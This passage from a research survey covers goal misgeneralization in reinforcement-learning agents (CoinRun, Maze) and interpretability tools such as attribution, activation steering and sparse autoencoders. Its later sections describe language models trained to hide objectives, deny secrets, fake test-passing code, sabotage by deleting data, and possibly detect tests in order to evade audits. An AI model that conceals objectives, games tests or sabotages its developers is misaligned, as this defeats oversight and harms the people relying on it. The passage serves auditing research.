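An agent that misses the coin might be pursuing something else or following a fixed routine. To separate these cases, Langosco and colleagues build on a distinction that *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) made precise. A device description lists what a system does in each situation, while an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system acts sensibly to reach it. A falling stone is best described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. The two descriptions are about equally simple for a thermostat. A network that plays Go well is far easier to describe by its goal, since listing its responses would take an enormous table.

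Let τ be everything the system saw and did during one episode. Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable τ is under each description:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d).

The first sum covers every candidate goal R, and the second covers every candidate device d. In each, η is the probability assigned to that candidate beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the test environment and, on average over its episodes, p_agt is greater than p_dev. In other words, the system does badly by the intended standard, but a goal still explains its behaviour better than a list of responses does. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is

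p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Suppose a game has three situations (clear ground, a pit and an enemy) and three actions (run, jump and wait). A device assigns one action to each situation, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible devices. The two possible goals are the coin and the end of the level. The coin hangs above clear ground, where a player aiming for it would jump. All devices are equally likely beforehand, as are both goals, and nobody makes mistakes.

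The player meets all three situations, handles the pit and the enemy correctly, and runs under the coin to the end. Only one device would have done all this, so p_dev is 1/27. One of the two goals predicts the whole path, so p_agt is 1/2. The probability that the player is an agent is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/27), or about 0.93. In a level with only clear ground, a third of the devices would have behaved the same way, and the probability would be 0.6. Running right looks goal-directed mainly because the player also has to get past obstacles.

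The definition depends on which goals the researchers include. Langosco and colleagues tested it on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid, where they could list every accessible square as a possible goal. Some paths led to the target, some led efficiently to the target's old location, and others moved at random until they met a familiar route. Only the paths to the old location should count as goal misgeneralization. Listing all the goals an agent might have is much harder in a game like CoinRun. The definition also concerns only behaviour, not what happens inside the network.

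*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses another test for intent, based on whether an agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent would still have run to the end of the level if the coin had been guaranteed, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does adapt its behaviour to the coin, so it does intend to get it.

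### Attribution after the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco used the published attribution tools to see what had changed inside the 2020 network. In the altered levels, the coin generally no longer had positive attribution. They also recalculated the features from these levels. One feature had clearly detected coins in ordinary levels, but now coins appeared in several features, some of which also contained buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network seemed to respond to coins differently depending on their surroundings, and jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive.

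They found it clearer to plot the value estimate over one game. The estimate may have risen slightly in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Hilton replied in the comments. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the attribution results:

- CoinRun exists in two slightly different versions. The 2020 network had trained on one, while the altered levels used the other, which lacks the markers for the agent's speed. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
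- jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The original coin feature might still have had some effect on the value but too little to be selected. Hilton suggested choosing the features from ordinary levels and recalculating only the attributions.
- The image patches that activate a feature most strongly are extreme examples. Coins can appear in most of them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

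Hilton also pointed out that the coin's attribution could fall because the coin feature responds less to a coin in an unusual place, or because the later layers give the same response less weight. In the formula for φ_i, the first would reduce a_i and the second would reduce the average gradient. He thought both had probably happened but that it would be interesting to check. His objections make it hard to say why the attributions changed, but they do not affect the finding that the agent ran past the coin.

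### A wall the agent could run through

The forum post suggested that the policy and the value function had both learned to favour the end of the level over the coin. Koch and colleagues examined this further in the 2022 version of their paper by comparing the value function's estimates with and without a coin (n = 950) and making gradient maps of the same output. They ignored the signs of the gradients because they were often hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the expected reward.

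In both ordinary and altered levels, the maps strongly highlighted the end wall, but only occasionally the coin, enemies or buzzsaws. The researchers say the maps alone show only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still have mattered somewhat. Comparing the estimates with and without a coin tests this more directly, because it changes the coin itself.

Then they made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases the agent went through it and kept going. The value function and the policy had therefore learned different proxies. The value function responded mainly to the wall, while the policy just moved right.

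The value function guides the policy only during training, and no training level continued beyond the wall, so training would not have corrected a disagreement between the two there.

The two outputs also need different information. With the discount used in training, a coin 100 steps away is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90% of the full reward, and a coin ten steps away is worth about 99%. An accurate value estimate therefore requires information about how near the end of the level is. The policy needs this information less, because moving right is nearly always correct. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly argues that accurate value estimates can depend on features that a good policy does not need. In its experiments, agents trained on more levels ended with less accurate value estimates but did better on new levels.

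The permeable wall also raises the question of whether the policy had a goal at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning but says that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. A policy that keeps moving right after passing the end of the level looks more like a shortcut policy. Saying that its goal is to be as far right as possible describes the same behaviour as saying that it moves right, and is no simpler.

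### Why attribution gave no warning

One explanation is that the displays showed what raised the value function's estimate, and people mistook this for what the agent was trying to reach. Rohin Shah's summary of the forum post says that both the policy and the value function paid much more attention to the wall than to the coin. But the post's attribution results covered only the value function, and the permeable wall later showed that the policy was different. This mistake is avoidable, since the same tools can also calculate attributions for the policy.

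Another explanation is that the coin and the end wall always appeared together. Hilton and colleagues had recognized this problem in 2020, when they tried to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, a network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give the same estimate in ordinary levels.

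Even identical attributions can hide a difference. A third network might add the 2 points only when it detects both objects:

rise in value = 2 × coin × wall,

where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Integrated Gradients gives the coin 1 point and the wall 1 point, exactly as for the network that simply adds 1 for each. But if the coin appears without the wall, one network's estimate rises by 1 point and the other's does not rise at all. The 2020 network may have worked somewhat like the third one, which would explain why the coin had positive attribution in ordinary levels and generally lost it when it moved. This is only a guess, given Hilton's objections to the comparison.

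The remaining difficulty is that "move right" does not correspond to any object in the image. Suppose the policy's score for moving right is 5 whatever is on the screen. Then F(a) and F(0) are equal, and Integrated Gradients gives every feature an attribution of zero. A real policy also reacts to hazards, so its map would highlight the pits and enemies that make it jump or wait, but not its general tendency to move right. A viewer could learn something from the fact that the coin isn't highlighted, but only after asking why.

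This last problem seems the most serious for detecting a proxy like the CoinRun agent's, because it would remain even if researchers explained the policy with a perfectly accurate method. The first two were easier to address. The attribution display had already highlighted the coin, so researchers could have removed it from ordinary images and measured how the policy's outputs changed. That would have tested whether the agent needed the coin, without requiring new levels.

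Reading a policy's rules directly can reveal a preference for a position. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. The agent trained in a simple grid where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Even before the agent was tested elsewhere, the tree showed that it had learned a solution for that one layout and not the general task. When the researchers moved the target or the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it did not competently pursue another goal.

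## Maze agents and the search for a target inside the network

The CoinRun agent learned a direction, moving right, as its proxy. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mazes, where the proxies were a place and a colour. Other researchers have since examined these maze agents by using attribution maps, editing the network's internal activity, and retraining the agents hundreds of times.

### A corner and a yellow gem

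In Maze, which comes from the same collection of games as CoinRun, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze. For one experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they later put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region in that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward.

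In the other experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). It seemed to have learned to look for the colour rather than the shape. Nothing in training favoured either, so this counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

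A related game has keys and chests in a maze, and the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens with a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying.

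### Saliency maps of a maze agent

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made saliency maps for the policy of one of the networks trained with cheese near the top right corner. Several of the network's 15 outputs have the same effect, so for some maps they combined all the outputs that move the mouse in a given direction.

In a maze with no cheese, the network gave a probability of more than 80% to moving up, towards the corner. In another maze, where the mouse could move up but moving left brought it closer to its goal, the network gave left a probability of 96%. This suggests that the first result was not just a preference for moving up.

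With the cheese at the bottom left, the network assigned a probability of 69% to moving right. The saliency map highlighted the mouse's position and a broad area in the top right corner, but the cheese only faintly. This proxy showed up on a saliency map, unlike the CoinRun agent's preference for moving right, perhaps because a map can highlight a place but not a direction.

In another, more confusing map, the mouse was equally far from the cheese and the corner, and it moved away from the cheese although the area near the cheese was bright. Trim and Grayston also describe the cheese in this map as having minimal activation, so it is unclear how bright it was. To test whether the agent was using the corner as a first stop on the way to the cheese, they put the mouse in the corner, with a straightforward path to the cheese on its left. The network gave moving left a probability of less than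 10%, which counts against the idea.

The best evidence for the corner bias came from removing the cheese and reading the action probabilities, which did not require a saliency map. This evidence came from individual mazes, so it does not show how often the network behaves this way. But researchers could run the test before they had seen the agent fail, as with the coin in CoinRun.

Trim and Grayston also looked at feature maps, which show the activity of each channel in a layer. In the first layer, channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none was notably active around the mouse or the cheese. In a later layer, some channels responded to the mouse, but none responded to the cheese alone, possibly because the network had learned to ignore it.

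That conclusion would have been wrong, because the information about the cheese was spread over several of the first layer's channels. When the researchers grouped pixels by their activity in all of the layer's channels at once, the cheese formed a distinct pattern. Other researchers had already found channels for the cheese deeper in the network.

### Channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They first tested it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the paths to the cheese and the top right corner separated. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was not just heading for the corner.

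Mini and colleagues' model used three distances to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was near the corner or near the fork where the paths separated. The researchers conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. They moved the cheese around a maze and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them, the activations were high wherever the cheese was.

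To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, they transplanted activity from one maze to another:

1. Run the network on maze B and record the activity of the 11 channels.
2. Run it on maze A, but replace the activity of those channels with the recording from B.
3. Check whether the most probable move at the fork in maze A has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the transplant should matter only when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they were the same. The policy therefore uses information about the cheese from these channels, but the channels also carry something else.

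In a further, less favourable comparison, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the 11 cheese channels, the average change was 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels, as expected, but most of their effect remained when its position was the same. The researchers acknowledge that the difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

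### Moving the target by editing activations

The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They chose a square in the maze and set the single activation at the corresponding point in one cheese channel, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability of the direct path from the start to the chosen square, adjusted for its length:

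P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t),

where π_i is the probability of making the correct move at step i, and t is the number of steps. For example, if the probabilities on a three-step path are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.324 and P is about 0.69. P is therefore not a success rate, since the mouse would take this path without a detour only 32% of the time.

In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all squares when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, as did real cheese, which the mouse often ignored when it was far away.

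An attribution map might show that the pixels around the cheese affect the mouse's next move, but a person would have to guess how. In these experiments, the researchers changed a quantity inside the network and predicted where the mouse would go, and it often went there. Pfungst had confirmed the horse's cue in the same way.

However, the channels represent the intended target, not the proxy. Mini and colleagues did not find channels for the corner, but they constructed a "top-right vector" by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the layer's original activity from its new activity. Adding this vector in 100 mazes made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. If the vector captured whatever normally draws the mouse to the corner, subtracting it should have weakened the attraction.

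It is also unclear whether the cheese channels represent a goal or just the location of an object. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activity for a maze without cheese from its activity for the same maze with cheese. They then changed the network's activity a to

a + α · (a_with − a_without).

With α = −1, the mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese. With α = +1, its behavior barely changed, although one might expect it to seek the cheese more strongly. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests the edit usually stops the network from detecting cheese at one location, without changing how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese in general.

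The search also relied on knowing what to look for. Mini and colleagues knew the cheese was the intended target, and they found the channels that track it by placing it where it had never been in training. Someone who did not suspect that location mattered might not have tried this.

### Detecting yellow through one colour channel

The apparent preference for colour over shape also depends on what the agent can detect. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that in a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking made the red line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many of the original tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the red line.

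The researchers therefore built a simpler version, with 5 by 5 mazes, clearly visible objects in pure colours, and no dead ends where one object could block the way to the other. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training mazes.

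The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each in 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem.

The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green. The table shows what appears in the red and green channels on a black background. None of the objects appears in the blue channel.

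| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

An agent can find the yellow line using only the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it can detect only the gem, so it seems to prefer colour. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both, and the line looks exactly like the one in training. It may then choose the line and seem to prefer shape. An agent that uses the red channel would do the opposite.

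To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they were using the green channel. Preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line.

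This changes the description of the agent's goal. "Reach yellow things" and "reach things that appear in the green channel" both fit the original result, but they make different predictions about a green line. Yellow is a natural category for people, but it may not correspond to anything the network computes. Many saliency maps would not reveal the difference because they combine the three colour channels into one value per pixel, as Langosco and colleagues did by averaging over the channels in their CoinRun maps.

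The explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same, so the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, about half of them pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. They also inferred the use of colour channels from the agents' behaviour, without looking inside any of the networks.

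Their results show that a finding about one network may not apply to another trained in the same way. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Mini and colleagues located the cheese channels in a single network, and a network retrained with a different seed might distribute the information differently.

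### Reading the policy from a decision tree

Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* later described the same method and its test in a grid with a fixed target and fixed lava.

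Decision trees are hard to train by the usual method because a small change to a threshold rarely changes the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the gradient is almost always zero. SYMPOL writes each question as

answer = round(σ(x − τ)),

where x is one feature of the situation, τ is the threshold, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. If x is 0.7 and τ is 0.5, σ is about 0.55, which rounds to 1, or "yes". The agent always acts on the rounded answer. When training calculates the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of σ, which is about 0.25 here.

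In the grid test, each question in the tree was whether a certain object was on a certain square near the agent. Under the tree's rules, the agent kept an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and did not step into lava. This was enough to reach the target in the training layout, so the agent did not need to respond to the target's position. After Marton and colleagues retrained the agent with the target and lava in random places, the new tree included rules for recognizing the target and walking into it. Neural networks trained on the fixed layout also got stuck when the layout changed, but nobody could have seen the reason by reading their weights.

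A decision tree also makes it easier to tell whether the agent ignores the target. If none of the tree's questions refer to the target, it cannot affect any move. An attribution map is less conclusive, because a target that is dark in the map might still affect the agent in other situations, or the method might have missed its influence.

Reading a decision tree gives an accurate account of an agent's policy only if the tree is the policy itself. A common alternative is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the two can differ considerably. In a pendulum-balancing task where scores closer to zero are better, a neural network scored −191, while trees fitted to such networks scored −1,251 or −854, depending on their size. Reading those trees would therefore give a misleading account of the network. SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly as the policy, scored −323.

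SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes (questions and final actions combined), few enough for a person to check. But they can perform much worse than a neural network on some tasks. In a game about landing a spacecraft, SYMPOL scored −57 and the neural network scored 241. SYMPOL's value function is still a neural network, so the tree does not show what the agent's estimates of future reward depend on. The tree in the grid test received named objects, like the SCoBot's tree in Pong, whereas the maze agents receive only images.

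## Language models trained with a hidden objective

Researchers found the maze agent's cheese channels by looking through the 128 channels of one layer. Language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, are usually much larger than the maze agent, and their individual units rarely correspond to anything people recognize. Sparse autoencoders help by splitting a model's activity into features that people can often name. Researchers have used these features to repair a classifier that relied on gender and to search language models for objectives that other researchers had hidden in them.

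### A classifier that used gender to recognize professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using inputs from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a rule based on gender worked just as well as one based on profession.

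The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It gave the right profession for 61.9% of them. When they scored the same answers as guesses about gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", 87.4% were right. These figures imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

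Most methods for correcting a shortcut need some examples in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works when there are no such examples, as when the X-rays for each diagnosis come from a different hospital. They mention a similar concern about language models trained on human approval. If people approved of exactly the desirable responses during training, we can't tell from the training data whether a model learned to give responses that people approve of or responses that are desirable.

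### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites the activity x of part of the model, which is a list of numbers, as a sum of features:

x = Σ_i f_i · v_i + b + ε.

Each v_i is a fixed direction that represents one feature, f_i is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x, but only a small fraction of them were active at once. Training achieves this by minimizing

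‖x̂ − x‖ + 0.1 · Σ_i |f_i|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning x without the error ε. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes activity.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reproduce x exactly by giving the first direction an activity of 3 and the second 4, for a penalty of 0.7. It could also use the third direction alone, with an activity of 5 and a penalty of 0.5. Training favours the second solution, which has one active feature instead of two. If (3, 4) is typical of texts about hospitals, the third feature may come to represent hospitals.

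This procedure doesn't guarantee that a feature will make sense to a person, but online workers recruited by Marks and colleagues found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. The SAEs also left 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and a shortcut could be hidden there.

### Ranking features and removing the irrelevant ones

The next step was to find the features that mattered to the classifier. Let m be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession, so that a higher m means a worse answer. The effect of feature i is the change in m when its activity is set to zero:

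effect_i = m(with f_i = 0) − m(as it was).

Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long. Attribution gives an estimate for many features at once:

effect_i ≈ −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i.

For example, if a feature has an activity of 2 and the gradient is −0.3, removing the feature should raise m by about 0.6. The probability of the correct profession would then fall to about 55% of its previous value, which would mean the classifier was relying on the feature. The gradient can give a misleading estimate when the change is large, so the researchers used a version of Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

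They called the whole procedure SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Use attribution to find the features with the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

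The researchers used attribution to pick out 67 features. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

The table compares SHIFT with other classifiers on the balanced biographies. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

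| Classifier | Profession correct (%) | Answers matching gender (%) | Profession correct, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

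The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence. After further training, the edited classifier was as accurate as one trained on balanced data, even though this training used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. Delzer and Bender warn that retraining can bring a shortcut back, but it did not do so here.

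The person's judgement worked as well as labelled data for choosing which features to remove. In the third row, the researchers used the balanced biographies to find the 55 features that contributed most to matching gender. Removing these features gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT but lower accuracy for the worst group. SHIFT could not have worked with neurons because the researchers could interpret essentially none of them.

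This is the most complete success for attribution in a language model discussed here. Attribution identified the shortcut and led to a repair, which the researchers tested on people who did not fit the pattern. But the task involved only two professions and a tiny language model. The researchers had also created the shortcut themselves, so they knew which features to suspect. Someone who did not know might still have wondered why a feature for women's biographies was helping to identify nurses, but a less familiar cue, such as a difference in how two websites format their biographies, would be easier to overlook.

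Better SAEs may find more of the relevant features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with SAEs specialized for rare concepts and reported a further 1.7% increase in profession accuracy.

### An auditing game with a flawed reward model

A conversational model is closer to an agent than the biography classifier, which has nothing like a goal. Developers often train conversational models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of a human judge. If the reward model gives high scores to something people don't want, the language model may learn to produce it.

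In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from a flawed reward model and to conceal this objective. Teams of researchers who did not know the objective then tried to discover it in an auditing game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams succeeded.

Four teams are too few to establish which tools help, and no team can play the same game twice. Anthropic therefore used a language model to build an automated investigator that can start afresh as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the investigator could question the model being audited, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. In one example, the investigator found signs through an interpretability tool that the model recommended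 bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic concludes that interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning the game. It also cautions that the success rates may not carry over to other models, because it used the same game to develop and test the investigator.

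How useful it is to search the training data may depend on how researchers plant an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues say the 2025 game inspired them to train models on documents describing a behaviour instead of on examples of it. A search of such documents can turn up a written description of the planted behaviour. A developer whose model had acquired a proxy goal by accident would be unlikely to find such a description.

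### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep simpler secrets. One model gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. A second gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A third followed encoded instructions but would not reveal them. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret, given the kind of secret to look for.

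To give the auditor a short list of SAE features, the researchers ranked them by

score = average activity × log(1/d),

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activity of 2 that is active once in every 1,000 words scores about 13.8. A feature with an average activity of 5 that is active on every second word scores only 3.5. The formula favours features that are unusually active, but unlike the ranking in SHIFT, it does not estimate whether they affect the model's answer.

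The SAE features and the logit lens both improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if it had to answer from an intermediate layer. The same information from the model before it was trained on the secret did not help, except for a weak signal about the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

However, methods that used only the model's text did better. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another method has the model write the user's next message, because the model was trained to keep the secret mainly in its own replies. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, text-only methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instructions, but no method worked well for the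 secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the interpretability tools did worse because a model can refuse a question without using its secret. The model's internal activity may then contain no trace of the secret for the tools to detect.

The way the researchers planted a secret also affected how easy it was to detect. In an earlier draft of the study, they trained the gender and secret-word models only on a narrow set of conversations, and the interpretability tools were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

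### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model than Pythia-70M, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One version of this training used only examples of good concealment. The other also included confessions marked as bad examples, and it produced models that were harder to audit. Combining the two ways of training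 in each of the 14 behaviours with the two ways of training concealment gave 56 models.

An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The table gives success rates for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

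| Tools available | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools work only with the model's text, and each uses another language model to generate a wide range of prompts. Without the generated prompts, the same methods were no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the investigator often didn't use the methods. For example, it never tried continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could.

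Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, holds many conversations with a model and scores them for concerning behaviour. Its transcripts helped the investigator find some behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, but distracted it from others it would have found without them.

Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations, similar to what researchers did with the maze agent. Here the vector was meant to make the models more honest, but the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

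### When sparse autoencoders helped

SAEs helped little overall with any of the four types of model. They did help with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. For one model with this bias, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary conversation and in 8 of 16 using SAEs. The SAEs had revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Two of the tools in the table did better on the same model, with 15 successful runs each.

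In another case, the SAEs found a relevant feature but the investigator did not use it. The model faked solutions to programming problems by writing code that produced the tests' expected answers. One of its active features concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for faked solutions. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as investigators become more capable.

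These results do not directly test attribution, because the SAE tool selected features by activity, as did the ranking used by Cywiński and colleagues. The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active features at each word, and discarded those that did not fit a common theme. SHIFT could select features by their contribution to an answer because there was an answer to explain and a label giving the correct one. An auditor who has not yet seen a model do anything strange does not know which of its outputs to explain.

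Other tools that use the model's internal activity had mixed results. The five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and from examples of good concealment, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models that had also learned from bad examples. No tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points for the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and their concealment from both good and bad examples.

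Text-based methods do not always work best, though. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to the models' text alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately performed badly on tests.

### An audit for saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested its auditing procedure on models that tried to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three such models and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. They did not train the three models to conceal the sabotage.

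An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five correctly. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging hid it because all five models sometimes behaved badly in other ways. Averaging had similarly hidden the blue bands around the aeroplanes.

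The audit examined the model's behaviour without using interpretability tools. It suggests that questioning a model can be enough to expose an objective that it already acts on and does not conceal. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that subtler sabotage, or a model that detected that it was being tested, would be harder to catch.

### How planted objectives differ from proxy goals

In all of these experiments except the one with saboteurs, every model investigated had a hidden behaviour. The AuditBench investigator made ten guesses about each model and was not penalised for wrong ones, so its success rate does not show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. In the test with saboteurs, the researcher saw some warning signs in the harmless models too, although he thought each of them was more likely harmless than not.

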